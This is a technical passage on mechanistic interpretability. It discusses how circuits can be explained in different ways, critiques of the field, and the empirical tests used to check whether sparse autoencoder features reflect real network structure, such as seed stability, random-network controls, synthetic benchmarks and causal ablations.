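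A single circuit can also have more than one interpretation. With inputs of 0 or 1, the neuron ReLU(a + b − 1) outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so it computes "and" if 1 stands for "true". If 0 stands for "true", it computes "or", because it outputs 0 whenever at least one input is 0. The numbers alone do not determine which interpretation is correct, though the way later layers use them might make one more natural.

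Several explanations may be acceptable if the purpose is to check behaviour on known kinds of input. An explanation that sorts inputs into groups the network treats alike lets a tester check each group instead of each input, even if other groupings are possible. The choice of explanation matters more on new inputs. If a = 3 and b = 0, the comparing circuit alone gives 1.5 after averaging and would answer "yes", while the counting circuit gives −0.5 and would answer "no". The whole network gives 1 and answers "yes". Drori's pruned pronoun circuits had the same problem in a trained model.

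### Whether complex systems have short explanations

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the search for mechanisms starts from a mistaken assumption, because large models are complex systems in which many weak, non-linear connections jointly produce behaviour. On this view, researchers should not expect to explain a model from its neurons and circuits, just as meteorologists do not predict the weather by following molecules.

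Their central argument is that an advanced model probably can't be compressed into an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation takes up perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph were enough, they suggest, a much smaller model could probably have done the same work. A shorter explanation also has to omit exceptions, which are often where the risks lie.

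Hendrycks and Hiscott also list disappointing results, including the BERT neurons whose apparent meaning changed from one text collection to another. Researchers spent months studying the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla and found a group of neurons for one task, but these worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting from patterns across many neurons and using them to control behaviour, an approach called representation engineering.

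Modular addition partly supports the compression argument, because the network has a short explanation and a one-line program can replace it. But a task without a short program may still have an understandable mechanism. No rule derives a person's birthday from their name, so a model that knows many birthdays has to store them. A complete explanation would be as long as the list, but the way the model looks up an entry could still be simple. Researchers also rarely need to explain a whole model at once. To understand one answer, they need only the parts that affect it, although the thousands of neurons behind simple arithmetic suggest that there can be many such parts.

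The objection about exceptions is harder to answer. One response is to measure what an explanation leaves out. Yip and colleagues proved a limit on the error that holds for every input, including any exceptions. However, their network was tiny, and the limit was many times larger than the actual error. They also share part of the concern, warning that explanations which skip the non-linear steps may be unusable for worst-case guarantees.

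The two approaches also differ less than the AI Frontiers essay suggests. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found the shared disc by studying groups of neurons together, after comparisons of formulas had suggested two algorithms. When representation engineering controls a model by moving activations along a direction, it relies on the linearity assumption and can fail where that assumption is false. A top-down method may not need a short mechanism, but it still needs evidence that the pattern it changes has the same effect in unusual cases.

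## Tests that separate the network's structure from the method's

A TopK SAE returns a sparse code even for random noise. To learn about the network itself, researchers need tests that would turn out differently if the network lacked the structure the method assumes.

### Training the same SAE twice

One test is to retrain the SAE with a different random seed, which changes only its starting weights. If the data and the method's assumptions together determine the features, both runs should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tried this on one layer of Pythia-160M, training two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

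Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder vectors and once for the atoms. A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times and a similarity of at least 0.7 both times. Only 42% of latents met this standard, and only 30% did for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B.

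The share of latents found in only one SAE fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and higher values of k reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of latents appeared in both runs.

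A latent can be interpretable even when it has no counterpart in the other run. One such latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activations well. The latent paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments inside longer words.

Disagreement between runs shows that the seed determined some of the latents, so a single dictionary is not a complete list of the network's features. The latents may still be accurate, because two different tilings of a circle can both describe it accurately. Agreement between runs is also limited evidence of accuracy, since both runs rely on the same assumptions and may contain the same errors. In the example of "short", an L1 penalty favours the merged atom whatever the seed, so the greater stability of L1 SAEs does not mean their features are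 more accurate.

Agreement between SAEs can even come from a shared random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. They suspect this explains why another study found matching latents in adjacent layers.

### Tying atoms to the data

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) try to make training more stable by restricting where atoms can lie. Each atom must be a weighted average of data points, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. If the data points are (1, 0) and (0, 1), an atom at (0.5, 0.5) is allowed but one at (1, −1) is not. Averaging over every activation would take too much computation, so the team averages over the centres of 32,000 clusters of activations instead. A relaxed version lets each atom move slightly away from these averages.

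The team trained each design four times on the image model DINOv2 and measured the average cosine similarity between atoms paired across runs. It was 0.54 for a TopK SAE and 0.93 for the relaxed archetypal SAE, although both explained about 89% of the variance. The team interprets 0.54 to mean that roughly half the atoms matched and half were new. The same average could also arise if every atom differed from its counterpart by about 57°.

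Some of the improvement may come from the method itself. The published pseudocode starts each atom at a cluster centre and keeps the centres fixed during training. If all the runs use the same centres, they also start from the same dictionary, so a stricter test would recompute the clusters for each run. The restriction also depends on the assumption that features lie close to averages of real activations. If that assumption is false, the result would be wrong even if it were stable across runs.

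### Networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has not learned any features. If it gets the same score on a measure as a trained network, a high score is not evidence of learned features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. As a control, they replaced the trained model's token embeddings with fresh noise at every token, so that a word no longer had a consistent vector.

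A language model wrote labels for 100 latents from each SAE and then used the labels to judge which tokens would activate each latent. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar, while those for the noise control were close to chance. Trained and random networks also had similar reconstruction scores.

One possible reason sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find latents for particular words in random networks is that text is already sparse before a network processes it. If an input is x = Dz with a sparse code z, a random layer W turns it into Wx = (WD)z. The dictionary changes from D to WD, but the code stays the same, so an SAE can still find these latents. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser than they were, and they leave open which effect matters more.

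The usual scores did not separate the trained networks from the random ones, but a measure of the variety of tokens each latent responded to did. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety, while in random models they remained specific to one or a few tokens.

These results seem to conflict with earlier ones. Bricken and colleagues found that label scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models, and another team found that SAEs extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw a gap between trained and random models at the smallest sizes they tested, but it narrowed as models grew. They suggest that chess differs because its useful concepts, unlike many words, don't have to be rare.

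Someone could also object that an SAE is correct when it finds word latents in a random network, because that network does preserve information about words. Heap and colleagues largely accept this. Their paper was first called *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the new title makes a narrower claim about the measures. A measure that distinguishes trained from random networks shows that training changed something the SAE can detect, but not that each latent is a feature the network uses.

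### Data with known features

Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features, so researchers also test SAEs on synthetic activations built from a known list. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) built activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with an average of 20 active at a time. It gave four SAE designs the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity.

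When all the features were equally common, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. The BatchTopK SAE explained about two thirds of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 features matched one of its atoms with a cosine similarity above 0.8. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs did about as badly.

In a more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the others recovered 7–9%, mainly the most common ones. Reconstruction error therefore could not distinguish the better dictionary from the worse ones, as in the toy clusters of Hindupur and colleagues.

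This benchmark is demanding because K log(N/K), the quantity from compressed sensing, is slightly over 100, and the space has only 100 dimensions. But TopK's success on the simpler version shows that the activations contained enough information to find the directions.

There isn't enough evidence to conclude that TopK is the best design. Korznikov and colleagues found no comparable advantage on real activations. They also tested the four designs on SynthSAEBench, the benchmark with correlated features. At k = 20, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest atom was 0.64 for TopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who created the benchmark, had found that Matryoshka SAEs learned the best latents. The two teams probably trained their SAEs with different settings, in which case the ranking depends on more than the design.

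Fel and colleagues tested SAEs on real image models, using collages whose contents they knew. Each collage had four objects chosen from 9 to 20 kinds, such as different gems. They trained SAEs on a model's activations, with one latent for each kind, and measured how accurately the best latent indicated whether an object was present. TopK SAEs scored 81–83% and archetypal SAEs 95–96%. If all kinds are equally common, a latent that never activates is right 56% of the time with 9 kinds and 80% with 20, so the TopK scores are less impressive than they seem.

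The team also compared atoms with the directions that an image classifier's final layer uses to recognise each class. For the largest dictionaries on ResNet, the average alignment between a class direction and its closest atom was 0.31 for TopK and 0.62 for the relaxed archetypal SAE. Because these directions are part of the network, the comparison is more direct evidence than a synthetic benchmark, but it covers only one layer and the features that correspond to classes.

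If an SAE fails on data that researchers built to meet all its assumptions, its training is unreliable even under favourable conditions. Success shows that the method works when those assumptions hold, but not that a language model meets them.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues also tested the usual scores by training SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some parts held at random values:

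- In the frozen-decoder version, the atoms remain random directions and only the encoder learns.
- In the frozen-encoder version, the encoder's directions remain random, while its thresholds and the atoms learn.
- In the soft-frozen version, each atom can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

If a score depends on learned features, it should fall sharply in these versions. For BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active latents, the results were as follows:

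| | Variance explained | Detecting a concept from one latent | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Concept detection has a chance level of 0.5. In the editing test, researchers copy latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that people in Paris speak French. The score is the average of success at changing the first fact and success at preserving the second. Labels for latents were nearly as accurate in the soft-frozen version (0.88) as in the fully trained SAE (0.90).

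The paper concludes that the random versions match trained SAEs, but its own statistics weaken that claim. Across several models and layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for reconstruction, 21 of 30 for concept detection and 20 of 30 for editing.

The version that comes closest is also the least random. An atom with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction perpendicular to that starting direction, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, which leaves considerable room for learning. Raising the limit to 0.95 reduces the possible learned part to about 0.31, but the scores for detection and editing were still 0.637 and 0.681.

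A low editing score is also hard to interpret. An edit that changes nothing averages 0.5, because it fails completely at changing the target and succeeds completely at leaving everything else unchanged. On Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs scored only about 0.53 and one failed SAE that explained none of the variance scored 0.485, so similar scores on that model reflect the test more than the quality of the SAEs.

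For any of these measures, the evidence for learned features is the gap between the scores of a trained SAE and its random versions, not the trained SAE's score alone. Korznikov and colleagues recommend reporting this gap separately for each measure and repeating the comparison with several seeds.

### Comparisons with simple probes

Another test is whether latents are useful for a practical task. Korznikov and colleagues cite two discouraging results from 2025. In March, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and gave SAE research lower priority. On a benchmark called AxBench, simple baselines steered language models better than SAEs did.

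A linear probe has an advantage over an SAE in detecting a concept because the probe learns from labelled examples, while the SAE learns without labels. If the SAE performs worse than the probe, this shows that it has lost information in the activations or made that information harder to use, for example through absorption. It does not show that the network has no sparse features. Even if the SAE performed better, this would not show that the network uses the SAE's latents, because a latent can predict a label without affecting the model's behaviour.

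*Position* (2025) recommends using SAEs to discover unknown concepts. A probe cannot do this alone, because someone first has to choose a concept and label examples of it. Comparing SAEs with probes on known concepts therefore misses the main benefit of an SAE when the goal is discovery. But a newly discovered concept still needs checking, for example by labeling fresh examples of it and training a probe that doesn't depend on the SAE.

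How well steering works depends on the choice of latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Arad and colleagues, which distinguished latents that mainly respond to input patterns from latents with an understandable effect on the output. Some steering failures could therefore come from choosing latents by what activates them.

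### Whether a latent changes the output

In May 2026, Anthropic published a preliminary note on latents that look alike but have different effects. Two latents in a cross-layer transcoder both responded to "green" and promoted similar words. When the team asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first latent changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. But when they asked for the hex code of green, suppressing the second latent changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. A latent that has no effect on one prompt may therefore still be important on another.

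One of the two latents connected strongly to later latents for hex codes, and the other to later latents for naming colours. To test whether such connections help predict a latent's effect, Anthropic collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent changed the answer to a given prompt, and the language model Opus 4.7 ranked the latents by how likely each was to be that one. A score of 0 would mean the correct latent always came first, and random guessing would score about 0.5.

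With only the texts that activated each latent most, the score was 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding the connections improved the score by lowering it to 0.381, and adding the words each latent promoted lowered it further to 0.355. The team chose latents with similar descriptions, so the test probably understates how informative labels usually are. It still shows that two latents can fit almost the same label and have different effects.

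Hoang and colleagues ran a larger test on three SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. They looked for latents that were active on at least 90% of the examples of a task, such as copying the word that had followed an earlier phrase. On a task that involved matching groups of words to labels, removing nine TopK latents reduced accuracy from 100% to 18%. Removing any strongly active latent may disturb a network, so they also removed nine other latents with similar frequency and strength, which left accuracy at 94% on average. Removing the chosen latents did more damage than removing the controls in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, although in one case accuracy was 96%, compared with 98% for the controls.

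They then removed single latents on up to 64 prompts each and compared the changes in the model's scores for every possible next token. If a latent worked as a fixed steering direction, these changes would point the same way each time. They did so in only 3 of 239 cases for latents from the copying, rule-following and translation tasks, and for only 25 of the 10,632 latents that were linked to facts about cities and had enough data. Between 14% and 36% of the factual latents, depending on the SAE, had effects with some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions.

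A latent's effect may need to vary between prompts, since a latent that helps to copy a word has to promote "apple" on one prompt and "car" on another. The results therefore count against treating latents as fixed steering directions, but not against the idea that the network uses these latents. Repeating the measurements on random directions would help to show how much of the variation comes from the network's later layers. Most of the effects in the copying, rule-following and translation tasks fitted none of the patterns the researchers looked for.

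A causal test with matched controls can show that, on the tested prompts, the network's output depends on a latent's direction. It does not prove that the latent is a single feature, because a merged atom like the one for "short" can also pass.

### Checking an assumption step by step

Researchers can combine these tests to check a particular claim. Suppose an SAE has separate latents for cold, mild and hot weather, and a researcher wants to know whether the network has three features or one continuous scale.

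1. State the assumption and work out what it would produce by itself. A sparse code can divide a continuous scale into specialised latents, so this SAE might find the same three latents in either case.
2. Measure the activations without the SAE. The researcher can average them at each temperature and check whether they form three tight groups or a steady progression. Repeating the measurement on a network with random weights shows how much of the pattern comes from the text. Lubana and colleagues made a similar comparison for their assumption about time by shuffling the positions in each text.
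3. Apply a method with a different assumption, such as fitting a curve through the averages. Both methods should reconstruct the activations about equally well, so that a difference in accuracy doesn't decide the matter. The researcher should also train the SAE with several seeds.
4. Find an intervention for which the two descriptions make different predictions. If the network uses a scale, moving an activation to a point on the curve between mild and hot should make the model act as if the weather were warm. If it has separate features, the model should stay with one of them or switch abruptly. Moving the activation equally far in random directions provides a control.

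If the two methods produce the same description, that description does not depend on the assumption on which they differ, though it may still depend on one they share, such as linearity. If they produce different descriptions and no intervention provides evidence for one over the other, the researcher should report both.
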